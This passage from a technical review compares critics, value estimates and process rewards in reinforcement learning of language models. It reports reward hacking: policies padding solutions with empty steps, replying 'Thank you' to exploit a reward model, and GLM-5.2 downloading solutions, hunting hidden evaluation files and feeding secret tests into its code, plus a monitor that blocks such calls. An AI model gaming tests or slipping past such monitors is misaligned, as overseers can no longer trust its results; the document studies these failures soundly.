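Extra rollouts alone didn't help, so the improvement must come from how ProVer uses them. The choice of turns also mattered, since the larger model averaged 59.7%, no better than GRPO, when turns were chosen at random. On the search task, only 19.5% of random choices produced a positive estimate, compared with 62.5% of the judge's. CriticSearch used the same judge model, GPT-5.4 mini, but turned its verdicts on individual actions directly into rewards. ProVer beat it in five of six comparisons. With a stronger judge,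 the full GPT-5.4, ProVer did slightly worse on all three tasks than with the mini version. The averages come from repeated tests, which account for random variation in evaluation but not for differences between training runs, so small gaps mean little.

For the larger model, ProVer generated between 2% and 17% more text than GRPO, depending on the task. *FOCUS* (2026) uses a critic to estimate values at every state and generates extra continuations only from the states where they should reduce the critic's error most. It also improved on critic-free methods on long tasks. Restarting a task from the middle is easy in a simulated shop or household, but much harder once an agent has sent an email or changed a live website. A critic can still estimate values in those cases when new continuations are impossible.

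## Experiments that pay out value estimates as rewards

CriticSearch is one of many methods that use a model's scores directly as rewards. Most experiments with these methods use mathematics problems and a process reward model, which scores every step of a written solution. The trainer adds the scores to the verified reward or replaces that reward with them. Whether the scores are value estimates depends on the labels the model was trained on.

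### Step labels from people and from continuations

For *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) paid people to judge individual solution steps. Their public dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 step labels from 75,000 mostly incorrect solutions. To be hired, a labeller had to agree with reference labels at least 75% of the time. The labels describe the step itself, so a model trained on them predicts whether a step is correct, not whether the solution will succeed.

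Because human labels are expensive, *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) replaced them with sampling. A language model, the completer, continues the solution N times from the end of each step, and a program checks the final answers. A step's soft label is the share of its continuations that reach the correct answer. This is a Monte Carlo estimate of the completer's chance of success, so a model trained on soft labels estimates value in the ordinary sense. The hard label is 1 if at least one continuation is correct and 0 otherwise.

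Hard labels exaggerate a step's value. If the completer succeeds with probability p, the label from N continuations is 1 with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. For p = 0.1, that is 34% with four continuations, 57% with eight and nearly 100% with 64. Wang and colleagues labelled 160 steps from grade-school problems by hand and found that the hard labels were right 86% of the time with four continuations, but less often with more. The exaggeration probably explains this decline, which the team attributed to false positives.

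Training with PPO and a score at the end of every step raised Mistral-7B's accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 28.6% to 33.0%. With a learned model that scored only the finished solution, accuracy reached 31.3%. The comparison doesn't include training on verified rewards.

Before reinforcement learning, Wang and colleagues used the process reward model to pick the best of 256 solutions and got 37.3% of a MATH subset right, against 35.1% for a majority vote. After the policy had trained on the model's scores, the majority vote did better, with 42.3% against the model's 41.1%. They suggest that the model was too weak to judge the improved policy. The policy might also have learned to write solutions that the model overrates, and the results don't distinguish between the two explanations.

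### When a good prospect and a correct step come apart

The policy may still have a high chance of success after a wrong step, because it may correct the error or make a later one that cancels it. On a hard problem, the chance of success can be low even after a correct step. If the completer succeeds 2% of the time from a correct step, all eight continuations fail in 85% of cases, and the hard label marks the step as wrong.

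In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) measured how much this matters by training process reward models on three kinds of label and giving them two tests. One was to find the first wrong step in a solution, or confirm that there was none. The other was to pick the best of eight solutions, with the choice scored only on its final answer.

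| Source of labels | Training samples | Finding errors (F1) | Picking solutions (% correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled continuations | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9 |
| Language model as judge | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3 |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9 |

*F1 combines the accuracy on flawed solutions with the accuracy on sound ones.*

Human labels were best for finding errors, although there were far fewer of them. The order reversed for picking solutions, but the differences were small, and a majority vote beat all three with 66.2%. The gap in error detection was widest on solutions that reach the right answer through a wrong step. A model trained on the Math-Shepherd labels found the error in 3.8% of these, and one trained on PRM800K found it in 38.2%. To remedy this, Zhang and colleagues kept only the examples where a language model judge and the continuations agreed on the location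 of the first error. This discarded about 60% of the data and produced better error detection than continuation labels alone.

Agreement with people can be higher on other tasks. In *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026), a model writes software tests meant to expose a bug, and human checkers left 404 of 450 step labels unchanged.

A value estimate can be accurate even if it stays high after an error, because the true value is high when the policy nearly always repairs that error. *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (Cui, Yuan et al., 2025) points out that a wrong step can help by ruling out an approach, though a label for correctness would penalize it. Correctness labels also don't separate correct steps that contribute nothing from those that help.

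### Why a policy seeks out errors in its reward

Suppose a process reward model gives an accurate score of 0.5 to all but one in a thousand of the starting policy's solutions. The exceptions open with a confident restatement of the problem, and the model scores them 0.9 when their true chance of success is 0.1. The average overestimate across all solutions is 0.0008, which hardly any test would detect.

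If these scores are the only reward in training, the restatement gets 0.9 and everything else gets 0.5, so the policy learns to open with the restatement every time. The average overestimate is then 0.8, even though the reward model hasn't changed. Its accuracy on the starting policy's solutions was a poor guide to its accuracy on the trained policy's solutions.

The same error does less damage in a critic than in a frozen reward model. New outcomes can correct the critic but not the frozen model. A high score from the reward model is also part of the training goal, whereas with a critic the goal is still to pass.

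Adding a verified reward helps if its weight is large enough. With weight w on a correct answer, the restatement earns 0.9 + 0.1w and an ordinary solution 0.5 + 0.5w, so the ordinary solution earns more once w exceeds 1. If the trainer sums the scores of 20 such steps, w has to exceed 20, because the final answer counts for less relative to the sum as the solution gets longer.

### Padding with empty steps

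Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) saw this happen in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, when they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2 model with PPO on mathematics problems. They added a process reward model's score for each step to a verified reward for the final answer. The process reward model had been trained on hard labels with eight continuations.

The number of steps grew quickly and accuracy fell. In one solution, the first five steps had sensible headings such as "Establish formula" and scored above 0.9. After that, the model wrote steps of a single word or symbol, which scored about 0.1 to 0.2 each, until the total return was 146. A correct answer was worth 5 in the main experiments, so a hundred of these short steps would earn about three times as much as solving the problem.

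The low scores for the empty steps may have been roughly accurate as estimates of the chance of success. The failure came mainly from adding them up, since every extra step with a positive score increases the total reward. In *Math-Shepherd*, Wang and colleagues had also used a score for each step as a reward, but they limited text to 512 tokens, which left little room for padding.

Gao and colleagues tested two remedies. *Clip* subtracts a threshold η from each score and caps the result at zero:

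reward = min(score − η, 0)

With η = 0.7, a step that scores 0.9 receives a reward of 0 and an empty step that scores 0.15 receives −0.55, so padding a solution with empty steps no longer raises its total reward. However, the rule doesn't reward good steps, and a solution with very few steps can avoid penalties.

*Delta* rewards each step with its own score minus the next step's score, except that the second-to-last step gets its full score and the last gets only the verified reward. If the first three steps of a four-step solution score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, their rewards are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. Leaving out the verified reward, the rewards from any step before the last through the end add up to that step's own score, so later padding can't raise the sum, and the total bonus for a solution is at most 1.

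Delta resembles potential-based shaping but has the opposite sign, and the shaping theorem doesn't cover it. In shaping, the extra return from a state is the same whatever the policy does next. With Delta, the extra return equals the score of the step the policy chose, so an overrated step still has an advantage over an accurately rated one. Delta limits how much the policy can gain from an error but doesn't remove the incentive to choose overrated steps.

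| Reward | Accuracy on MATH (%) |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 24.90 |
| Verified reward only | 30.58 |
| With raw step scores, after the first epoch | 11.16 |
| With Clip | 30.30 |
| With Delta | 30.68 |
| With Clip and Delta | 31.44 |

*The policy always picks its most probable next token.*

Training on raw step scores left the model much less accurate than it was before training. With both remedies, it scored 0.86 points higher than with verified rewards alone, a difference of about one standard error on a test of 5,000 problems. The combination also helped the other models that Gao and colleagues tried, on all but one of their measures, so there may be a small real benefit.

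### Adding up the scores or taking the worst

*Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) argues that summing the scores of reasoning steps is the main cause of such failures. The team trained a process reward model on the human labels in PRM800K, so its scores predict whether a step is correct and can be negative for a wrong one. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the sum of these scores, it collapsed at training step 25. By training step 80 its average benchmark score was about 30%, compared with 39.5% before this training.

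The policy had learned to write general remarks about how to approach the problem and then stop without solving it, because those remarks scored well while actual calculations risked a low score.

Their method, PURE, values a solution by its worst step. Every step up to and including the worst one gets the worst score as its return, and the steps after it get zero. Suppose five steps score 0.9, 0.8, −0.6, 0.5 and 0.4:

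| Step | Score | Return, sum of scores | Return, worst score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 2.0 | −0.6 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 1.1 | −0.6 |
| 3 (wrong) | −0.6 | 0.3 | −0.6 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |

With the sum, even the wrong step gets a positive return, because decent steps follow it. Ten more steps at 0.5 would add 5 to every return in the sum column and leave the last column unchanged. PURE doesn't need new training code, because it multiplies each score by a weight close to 1 for the lowest score and close to 0 for the others, then adds them up as usual.

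With this change, training was stable for more than 200 steps. It reached the accuracy of training on verified rewards in about 30% of the steps. Cheng and colleagues also tried a mixture in which a tenth of the 8,000 training problems had verified answers:

| Starting model | Verified reward | Step scores only | Step scores and 10% verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 40.6 | 40.3 | 43.3 |
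| Qwen2.5-7B | 43.8 | 45.6 | 47.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 48.3 | 49.3 | 53.3 |

*Average accuracy in percent on five mathematics benchmarks, from the best checkpoint of each run.*

The 5-point lead in the last row is less impressive than it looks because 4.5 of those points come from AMC23, a set of 40 problems, where the mixture solved nine more than verified rewards alone. The mixture also leads on the other two models, but by less.

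Reporting only the best checkpoint also leaves out what happened later in training. In every run that used only step scores, the policy eventually learned to exploit them. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B this happened at step 270, when the process reward rose while the verified reward, which the team logged but didn't use, dropped sharply. The policy had begun to answer with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing at all. The reward model scores each step without access to later steps, and it had no reason to mark these down as first steps. When a solution has only one step, the minimum score is that step's score, so these answers earned a high reward. Taking the minimum stops the policy from gaining reward by padding but can't penalize it for leaving out work. Cheng and colleagues conclude that some verified rewards are needed, and the runs with 10% verified rewards avoided this failure.

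Training with verified rewards could also fail. In one run that combined them with doubled process rewards, the answer checker began to accept long, repetitive solutions with correct final answers, and training collapsed within five updates.

PURE's rule also suits only some kinds of scores. Zhang and colleagues point out that scores from continuation labels already predict the final outcome, so the lowest one shouldn't decide the value of a solution. If the chance of success goes from 0.5 to 0.2 and then to 1.0 as the policy recovers, the minimum is 0.2 even though the solution is certain to pass. They found that the last score worked best for choosing between finished solutions with continuation labels, while the minimum or the product worked better with labels from people or a judge.

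### Paying for progress under a different policy

Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, still use value estimates but reward each step for the change in value instead of the value itself. A step that restates the problem doesn't change the chance of success, so it gets no reward. They report that earlier process rewards trained on automatic labels improved on learned outcome scores by only 1 to 2%.

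Their less obvious proposal is to measure the change under a separate policy, the *prover*. If Q^μ is the prover's chance of finishing correctly, the score that multiplies the gradient for step h is

Q^π(sₕ, aₕ) + α [Q^μ(sₕ, aₕ) − Q^μ(sₕ₋₁, aₕ₋₁)]

where π is the policy in training and α sets the weight of the progress term. If the prover were the policy itself, the bracket would be the policy's own advantage, which the ordinary update already contains, and exact values would give the same training direction as outcomes alone. VinePPO is a case of this, and its gains must therefore come from less noise.

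The prover can't be too strong or too weak. Suppose a step raises the policy's chance of success from 0.2 to 0.4. If the prover makes four attempts with the policy and keeps a correct one, its chance of success rises from 0.59 to 0.87. With 32 attempts, it rises from 0.999 to almost exactly 1, so the step seems to make no difference. A prover that never succeeds can't show a difference either. Setlur and colleagues prove that, with exact values, the policy improves most when the prover gives clearly different values to the policy's possible steps and doesn't rank them too differently from the policy's own values.

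The experiments used process advantage verifiers, which are models trained to predict the prover's progress, to train Gemma policies with 2 and 9 billion parameters. Test accuracy was more than 7% higher than with outcome rewards alone, and the policies needed about a sixth as many samples to reach the same accuracy. The weaker 2-billion-parameter prover worked better for both policies. The trained policies were also more likely to solve a problem at least once in up to 128 attempts, which is consistent with the claim that rewarding progress in failed attempts helps a policy explore.

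Setlur and colleagues also report that when they used a strong prover's value itself as the reward, the policy learned to do nothing but rephrase the question. A strong prover can solve the problem from a rephrased question, so each rephrasing gets a high score even if the value estimate is exact.

Progress rewards avoid this problem, but errors in the value estimates can still affect them. Over a whole solution, the prover's changes in value add up to the final outcome minus the starting value, so the sum can't mislead the policy. But the update credits each step only with its own change, much as GAE does at λ = 0. If a fixed verifier predicts progress where there is none, each update makes that step more likely. Setlur and colleagues list such fitting errors as a limitation of their method and suggest measuring progress with fresh continuations instead, which would take more compute.

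*Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL* (2026) supports the general approach with results from robotics. It trains a classifier to tell states and actions in successful attempts from those in failed ones, and uses the classifier's output to shape the reward. The paper proves that a policy that is optimal for the shaped reward is also optimal for the original sparse one. With the shaped reward, robot policies that take images and instructions as input trained about twice as fast and learned some tasks that they couldn't learn from sparse rewards alone.

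### Updating the scorer on verified outcomes

Freezing the reward model gives the policy time to find its errors. In PRIME, the method of Cui and colleagues, the reward model trains on every new batch of rollouts, using only the verified outcomes. It needs no step labels, because it builds on a construction from *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024). The scorer is a language model, and its score for a token is

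r(yₜ) = β log [π_φ(yₜ | earlier text) / π_ref(yₜ | earlier text)]

where π_φ is the scorer, π_ref is a frozen copy of the starting model and β is 0.05. A token that the scorer makes twice as likely as the frozen copy does gets 0.05 × 0.69, or about +0.035. Training treats the sum over all tokens as the log-odds that the solution is correct, and adjusts the scorer to fit the outcomes. TPPO's critic later used a similar sum as a value estimate. PRIME pays the token scores out as rewards, together with the verified reward.

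Cui and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B on worked solutions, then trained the resulting model either with PRIME or with verified rewards alone, using four rollouts per problem in both cases. After 240 steps, the average score over seven mathematics and programming benchmarks rose from 28.8% to 41.0% with PRIME and to 36.9% with verified rewards alone. PRIME needed 40% as many samples to reach the same training reward, and its final training reward was 6.9% higher. The sample count doesn't include the computation needed to run and train the scorer.

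Updating the scorer mattered, and the best results came from one that started as a copy of the policy and trained online. A reward model that had trained on extra rollouts beforehand did worse. Cui and colleagues also found that the scorer worked better as a source of rewards than as a value model inside the advantage estimate. This is surprising, because a policy can exploit a reward much more easily than a value model. It suggests that online updates can limit this exploitation, at least over a few hundred steps.

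Updates to PRIME's scorer can't remove the policy's incentive to write solutions that the scorer overrates. The token scores for a finished solution add up to the scorer's final prediction. Potential-based shaping would subtract that prediction at the end, but PRIME doesn't. The policy therefore still gains from overrated solutions until the next updates correct the scorer.

PRIME's advantage looks smaller in comparison with other work. On five mathematics benchmarks, the final PRIME model averaged 48.9%, while Cheng and colleagues got 48.3% from the same base model with verified rewards alone. The comparison isn't controlled, because the two teams used different training data and PRIME's model had the extra fine-tuning, but it suggests that part of PRIME's lead may depend on the baseline.

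*Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (2026) cites a 2025 finding that Qwen2.5-Math models improve substantially even with random or incorrect rewards, while Llama and OLMo models don't. A gain over a Qwen2.5-Math starting model is therefore weak evidence that the step scores were informative. PRIME's lead over verified rewards on the same model is better evidence, but that lead may not carry over to other model families.

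### Tests of exploitation in 2026

Newer experiments have confirmed that process rewards can help and that policies exploit them. *Rewarding the Scientific Process* (2026) reports that data-analysis agents were more accurate when trained with process rewards than with outcome rewards alone, reaching 78.7% on DABench and 64.8% on TableBench. With outcome rewards, the policy's choices became much less varied and the reward stopped rising after 200 steps. Process rewards reduced both problems.

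*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) reports the opposite result for a model that critiques other models' answers. The process reward measured how well its critiques matched human-written ones. When the measure counted only how many human points the model had covered, the model wrote far too many critiques. A measure that also penalized irrelevant critiques worked for a while, but later in training the model repeated the same critique over and over, and the process reward rose while the outcome reward fell. Gao and colleagues had found similar padding in mathematics, with a different kind of score.

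In all these experiments, researchers had to infer exploitation from final answers or from reading the text. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) built a task in which a program can calculate the correct process reward exactly. A set of rules determines whether an action is allowed or blocked, based on ten features such as the tool, the user's role and earlier violations. The model has to state the decision and name the features that caused it. There are only 124,416 possible combinations of features, so a program can work out which features caused each decision.

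Researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model for 150 steps on the exact reward and on several faulty versions of it, and measured the true score throughout. One faulty version checked only whether the features the model named were enough to determine the decision, so naming extra features never lowered the reward. Trained on this version, the model learned to name about eight features when three would have been enough.

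| Training reward | Final score from the training reward | Final true score |
|---|---|---|
| Exact (average of two runs) | 0.871 | 0.871 |
| Are the named features sufficient? | 0.940 | 0.667 |
| Are the relevant features included? | 0.974 | 0.692 |
| Is the decision correct? | 1.000 | 0.714 |

*The true score before this training was 0.731.*

Both scorers that ignored superfluous features made the model worse, even as the scores they gave approached the maximum. Scorers that rated explanations too high did about 2.3 times as much damage as scorers that rated them too low, when both kinds ranked the worse of two explanations higher equally often. The scorer that checked sufficiency and rated too high did harm in all ten repeat runs with other models and settings, though the amount varied and only seven results were clearly beyond chance. Overestimation is the more dangerous error in a reward,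 as it was for the action values in TD3, because the policy moves toward whatever is overestimated.

These scorers were hand-written rules rather than learned predictions of success, so the exact ratios may not apply to process reward models. The last row of the table also shows a problem with relying on outcomes. The model almost always stated the right decision, so all the rollouts in a group usually got the same reward, and the model learned nothing from 137 of the 150 steps. An accurate process reward taught the model to give better reasons, which an outcome check couldn't do.

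Before any training, Arunkumar and colleagues could predict which scorers would cause trouble by testing them on explanations deliberately padded, cut short or made wrong. Gao and colleagues had similarly added empty and repeated steps to correct solutions and checked whether the total reward rose. Such tests take little compute, but they cover only the tricks the researchers think of, and a policy may find others during training.

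## What developers of large models report

When developers trained language models mainly on human preferences, they typically used a critic. OpenAI's InstructGPT, from March 2022, set the pattern, which Lambert (2026), in *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, calls the canonical three steps. The model first learned to imitate answers that people had written. A reward model then learned from people's comparisons which answers they preferred. Finally, PPO trained the policy to score well with the reward model. PPO's critic, which started as a copy of the reward model, predicted the final score from an unfinished answer. That score was already a learned estimate, so the critic added a second network that could be wrong.

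### DeepSeek's reasons for dropping the critic

In January 2025, the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Moonshot AI released the reasoning models R1 and Kimi k1.5, which they had trained on verified answers without a critic. *DeepSeek-R1* gives the same two reasons as *DeepSeekMath* for leaving out the critic, which are that it takes a lot of memory and compute and that it is hard to train when the only reward comes at the end. It adds that long reasoning makes the critic's prediction even harder, because the model may later revise or contradict what it has written.

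The first reason is now weaker, because later experiments trained policies with critics a fraction of the policies' size. The second has held up better, since critics for models of 1 to 8 billion parameters mostly failed to track changes in the chance of success within a solution in the tests with sampled continuations.

DeepSeek also compared PPO and GRPO directly, on a model with 16 billion parameters, 2.4 billion of them active for each token. On the MATH problems, PPO with λ = 0.95, the default in most open-source code, did considerably worse than GRPO. With λ = 1, where the critic is just a baseline, PPO came close to GRPO. DeepSeek concluded that PPO needs extra computation to tune λ and extra memory for the critic, and that GRPO is more practical when resources are limited. That conclusion is reasonable for this model and task, but R1 has about 15 times as many active parameters and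 produces much longer solutions, and a λ just below 1 might have done better than either setting.

*DeepSeek-R1* mentions another difference between the methods that has little to do with critics. Both penalize the policy for moving away from a reference model, but PPO usually subtracts the penalty from the reward at every token. If the policy diverges equally at each token, a solution twice as long loses twice as much reward, which can discourage long reasoning. Developers can avoid this while keeping the critic, as Open-Reasoner-Zero did by leaving out the penalty.

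### Learned rewards and value-guided search

DeepSeek avoided using learned reward models for reasoning tasks, to score either final answers or individual steps. It had observed that policies exploit these models during large-scale training, and retraining the models to keep up would take more computation and complicate the process. Smaller experiments with process rewards also produced padded and empty answers, which supports the concern about exploitation.

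The first version of DeepSeek's report also described two unsuccessful attempts. One used process reward models, but DeepSeek found it hard to define a single step in general reasoning and to judge whether an intermediate step was correct. The other was a tree search in the style of AlphaZero. Because a language model has so many possible continuations, DeepSeek had to limit the search, which could trap it in a poor line of reasoning. The search also depended on a value model at every step, and DeepSeek couldn't train one accurate enough to keep improving the policy.

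DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of the training data because their correctness is difficult to verify. For general requests, where no program can check the answer, it still used two learned reward models. One was trained on 66,000 pairs of answers to score helpfulness, and the other on 106,000 labelled examples to score safety. DeepSeek used the preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final training stage, because the policy might exploit them if training went on for longer.

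The results show that a large model can learn long reasoning without a critic. R1-Zero, the version trained with reinforcement learning directly from the pretrained model, went from 15.6% to 77.9% on AIME 2024. Training took 10,400 steps of 512 rollouts each, or about 5.3 million in total. DeepSeek did not publish a matching run with a critic, so the results don't establish whether a critic would have reduced the number of rollouts. Two months later, Yuan and colleagues published their repaired PPO, which outperformed GRPO on a much smaller model.

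### Would an accurate critic discourage recovery?

In its Kimi k1.5 report, Moonshot AI raised a different objection to value functions, which would apply even if their estimates were perfect. If a model could either step straight towards the answer or make an error, a value function would penalize the error because the value after it is lower. Yet a model that makes the error, notices it and still reaches the answer has practised a useful skill. Moonshot preferred to reward the whole solution for its correct answer, so that the model could learn from trial and error.

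An accurate value estimate already counts the chance of recovery. Suppose the policy picks the two steps equally often. The direct step succeeds 80% of the time. After the flawed step, the policy notices the error 30% of the time, corrects it and is then certain to pass; otherwise it fails. The value before the choice is 0.55. If the model makes the error and recovers, the two steps get these advantages:

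| Method | The error | The correction |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome minus group average | +0.45 | +0.45 |
| Accurate critic, λ = 1 | +0.45 | +0.70 |
| Accurate critic, λ = 0 | −0.25 | +0.70 |

*The group average is taken as 0.55, as if every rollout in the group started from this choice.*

With λ = 1, the critic leaves the credit for the error unchanged and gives more credit to the correction. In a solution that passes, the error counts against the model only with λ = 0, and even then the correction gets a large reward. Training with λ = 0 teaches the model to avoid the error and to fix it if it happens anyway.

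Outcome rewards don't reinforce the error on average either. In the 70% of cases where the model fails to recover, the flawed step gets 0 − 0.55 = −0.55. The average is 0.3 × 0.45 − 0.7 × 0.55 = −0.25, the same as with the accurate critic. Dropping the critic makes the feedback on the flawed step noisier but doesn't change its expected direction.

Moonshot's objection is stronger for the policy that training might eventually produce. True value depends on how well the current policy recovers. If practice could raise its recovery rate from 30% to 95%, the flawed route would become better than the direct one, and its advantage would rise from −0.25 to about +0.08. But while the recovery rate is still 30%, training makes the flawed step rarer. If the step's probability falls from 50% to 5%, the model gets a tenth as much practice at recovering from it and may never reach the higher rate.

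Outcome-based training also has this problem because its updates depend, on average, on the same current success rates. The remedy is to encourage exploration, for example with a bonus for keeping the policy's choices varied, or to measure progress under a different policy, as Setlur and colleagues did with their prover. Both are possible with or without a critic.

An inaccurate critic can steer a policy away from the better choice. Suppose that trying a doubtful approach and checking it succeeds 60% of the time, while the direct route succeeds 50% of the time. If the critic underestimates the chance of recovering from errors and predicts only 20% success after the doubtful step, one-step differences in its estimates will penalize the better choice. Labels for step correctness can cause the same mistake. Moonshot's argument is therefore a good reason for caution with low λ and with rewards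 for correct steps, but a weak reason to avoid using a critic as a baseline.

Models have learned to reason at length both with and without bootstrapped value estimates. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that R1-Zero, trained on outcomes alone, suddenly began to use the word "wait" much more often when it reconsidered its work. ByteDance's repaired PPO kept solutions from collapsing in length even with λ = 0.95 for the policy, so bootstrapping doesn't always suppress long reasoning.

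### Schulman on value functions and PPO

John Schulman, first author of the papers that introduced generalized advantage estimation and PPO, later became chief scientist at Thinking Machines (Patel, 2026, *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*). In December 2025, a few weeks after Sutskever predicted to Patel that value functions would come into use, Schulman gave an interview to the software company Cursor. According to a summary on daily.dev, a site for programmers, he discussed why value functions were unpopular, among other topics.

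Other parts of PPO remained useful. According to Backlist, a website that summarizes technical posts, Schulman says the limit on each update has been useful during PPO's "second wave" in language models for reasons not anticipated in the original paper: numerical errors, asynchronous training, noise in the network's computations and effects on the variety of the policy's choices.

GRPO limits its updates in the same way as PPO. A developer can therefore use much of PPO without a critic, and the name of a training method doesn't reliably indicate whether it uses learned values.

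### GLM-5.2's return to a critic

The clearest return to learned values in a large released model came in June 2026 with GLM-5.2. The Chinese developer Z.ai (Zhipu AI) designed the 744-billion-parameter model for programming tasks that run for hours. According to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* (2026), an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, earlier GLM models had learned with GRPO. Attempts at GLM-5.2's training tasks were so long that the team split them into pieces. It couldn't easily average these pieces, so it switched to PPO, with a critic to judge each attempt individually.

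The difficulty comes from *compaction*, in which the software replaces older parts of an agent's record with a summary when the record grows too long, and the agent continues from there. Each stretch between summaries becomes a separate piece of training data. GRPO's average is a fair reference level only for rollouts that start from the same state. The fourth piece of one attempt may begin after the agent has found the bug, with an 80% chance of success, while the fourth piece of another may begin in the wrong file, with a 10% chance. Comparing these two pieces mostly measures the difference between their starting points.

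Compaction makes group comparison awkward but still possible. Trainers could compare whole attempts and give every piece the advantage of the attempt it came from. Attempts with more pieces would then influence the update more, but a trainer can correct for this by giving each attempt the same total weight, as FlashREINFORCE does.

A critic removes the need to compare attempts because it estimates the value at the start of each piece. In the example, a failure gets −0.8 in the first piece and −0.1 in the second if the estimates are accurate. When a piece ends before the task does, the trainer can bootstrap from the critic's estimate at the start of the next piece. A good critic could then penalize a summary that omits an important fact, while a poor one could fail to detect the omission and reward the summary.

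Hou and colleagues report that Z.ai used their single-rollout method, SAO, to train GLM-5.2 as an agent. Besides long tasks, they give changing environments as a reason to avoid groups. A group requires several attempts at the same problem, which may not be possible if the problem changes between attempts. They found SAO particularly effective in a simulated online setting, where the environment changes while the model learns.

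*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* (2026), also from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Z.ai kept using SAO and compacted segments for its next model, with a larger and more varied set of training environments. SiliconANGLE, a technology news site, reports that some of the exercises took days to complete. Waiting for a whole group to finish would waste even more time when exercises take that long.

The decision to keep SAO suggests that Z.ai was satisfied with it, but the models' scores don't show how much the critic contributed. Z.ai's repository page, *GLM-5.2 & GLM-5.1 & GLM-5* (2026), gives GLM-5.2 a score of 81.0 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, compared with 62.0 for GLM-5.1. On SWE-bench Pro, a set of software problems, the score rose from 58.4 to 62.1. Z.ai had also expanded the context from 200,000 tokens to a million, changed the model's attention layers and concentrated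 its training on long tasks. Any of these changes could account for much of the improvement.

The published ablations are better evidence about SAO's critic than GLM-5.2's scores are, but they used a policy with 30 billion parameters, about one twenty-fifth the size of GLM-5.2.

### How the model gamed its tests

The same release gives an example of verified rewards misleading a policy. GLM-5.2's programming tasks usually had a pass-or-fail reward, and during training the model found ways to pass without solving the problem. *Zhipu AI's GLM-5.2 closes in on closed-source leaders in coding marathons* (The Decoder, 2026) describes three of them: the model downloaded solution code from GitHub, searched the file system for hidden evaluation files, and chained commands to find secret test cases and feed them into its solution script. It did this more often than GLM-5.1.

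These rewards were verified, since the submitted code did pass the tests, but code could pass the tests without doing the task. More rollouts don't correct this error, because every successful trick produces another reward of 1. When a critic is inaccurate, by contrast, the test results provide evidence against its mistakes.

An accurate critic can make this problem worse. Suppose the model has a 30% chance of passing by honest work and a 98% chance once it has downloaded the solution. The download raises the expected reward, and therefore the true value, by 0.68, so an accurate critic using one-step differences gives the download command an advantage of +0.68. GRPO would need more rollouts to single out the download. Better credit assignment therefore helps a policy learn whatever behaviour earns reward, including cheating.

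Z.ai uses fixed rules to flag suspicious tool calls and a language model to judge whether each flagged call is an attempt to cheat. If it is, the system blocks the call and returns a dummy response, and the rollout continues. According to The Decoder, this avoids the instability that aborted rollouts would cause. The model can also still finish the task without cheating, whereas a score of 0 for the whole rollout would penalize the useful work that came before the cheating.

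The judge is a learned model in a process that otherwise relies on tests. It can miss a disguised trick or block a legitimate download, and it never checks calls that the rules fail to flag. Its errors have less effect than those of a process reward model, because it only allows or blocks calls and doesn't reward the policy for a high score. But the policy still gains if it finds a way to cheat that the filter misses.

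DeepSeek chose rule-based rewards because learned rewards were easy to exploit. Z.ai's experience suggests that rule-based rewards also become easier to exploit when the policy can run commands and download files.

### Feedback from teacher models

Several developers have adopted another source of feedback at every token, which Lambert calls multi-teacher on-policy distillation (MOPD). The developer trains separate specialist models for different fields, then uses them as teachers for a single final model. The final model writes its own rollouts, and a teacher gives feedback on each token based on how likely the teacher would have been to write it. Lambert traces the method to Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash and lists DeepSeek V4, NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra and the latest GPT models among the later models trained with it.

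A teacher's probability for a token measures what the teacher would do, not the student's chance of success, so it isn't a value estimate. It can still provide useful feedback in the middle of a long solution, without a critic. Its errors differ from those of a value estimate, since the student may copy a teacher's bad habit even when another choice would be more likely to pass.

Distillation from specialist teachers still requires reinforcement learning, because the teachers must first learn from rewards. To train them, the developer again has to choose between a critic and a simpler baseline. If developers report only that the final model learned by distillation, readers can't tell how its teachers estimated their advantages.

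### The cost of a comparison at full scale

To measure what a critic contributes to a large model, a developer would have to repeat the reinforcement learning without it and keep everything else the same. Lambert's figures show how much more expensive this has become:

| Model | Pretraining | Reinforcement learning | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | 2.66 | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| Reflection's Beam, October 2026 | under 4.1 | 7.1 | over 1.7 |
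| Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small, November 2026 | 0.11 | 0.44 | 4 |

*Millions of GPU-hours. The models used different chips, so only the ratios are comparable between rows. Lambert estimated the number of GPUs for Inkling's pretraining.*

For R1, repeating the run once would have taken about 5% as many GPU-hours as pretraining. For Beam, it would have taken another four weeks on about 10,500 GPUs, which is more than all of pretraining. Even then, a single pair of runs wouldn't be enough to distinguish a small benefit from chance. Developers understandably test such choices on smaller models, but the results may change with size. For example, how much λ matters depends on rollout length, which tends to grow as developers give their models harder tasks.

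The same figures weaken the argument that a critic requires too much computation. Much of the computation in reinforcement learning now goes into generating rollouts; Beam's training used more than 100 million of them. An ordinary critic only processes existing text, which is much faster than generating it. If a critic made one rollout per problem as useful for training as eight, it could save far more computation than it uses. DeepSeek's concern about memory remains, especially if the critic has to be as large as the policy.

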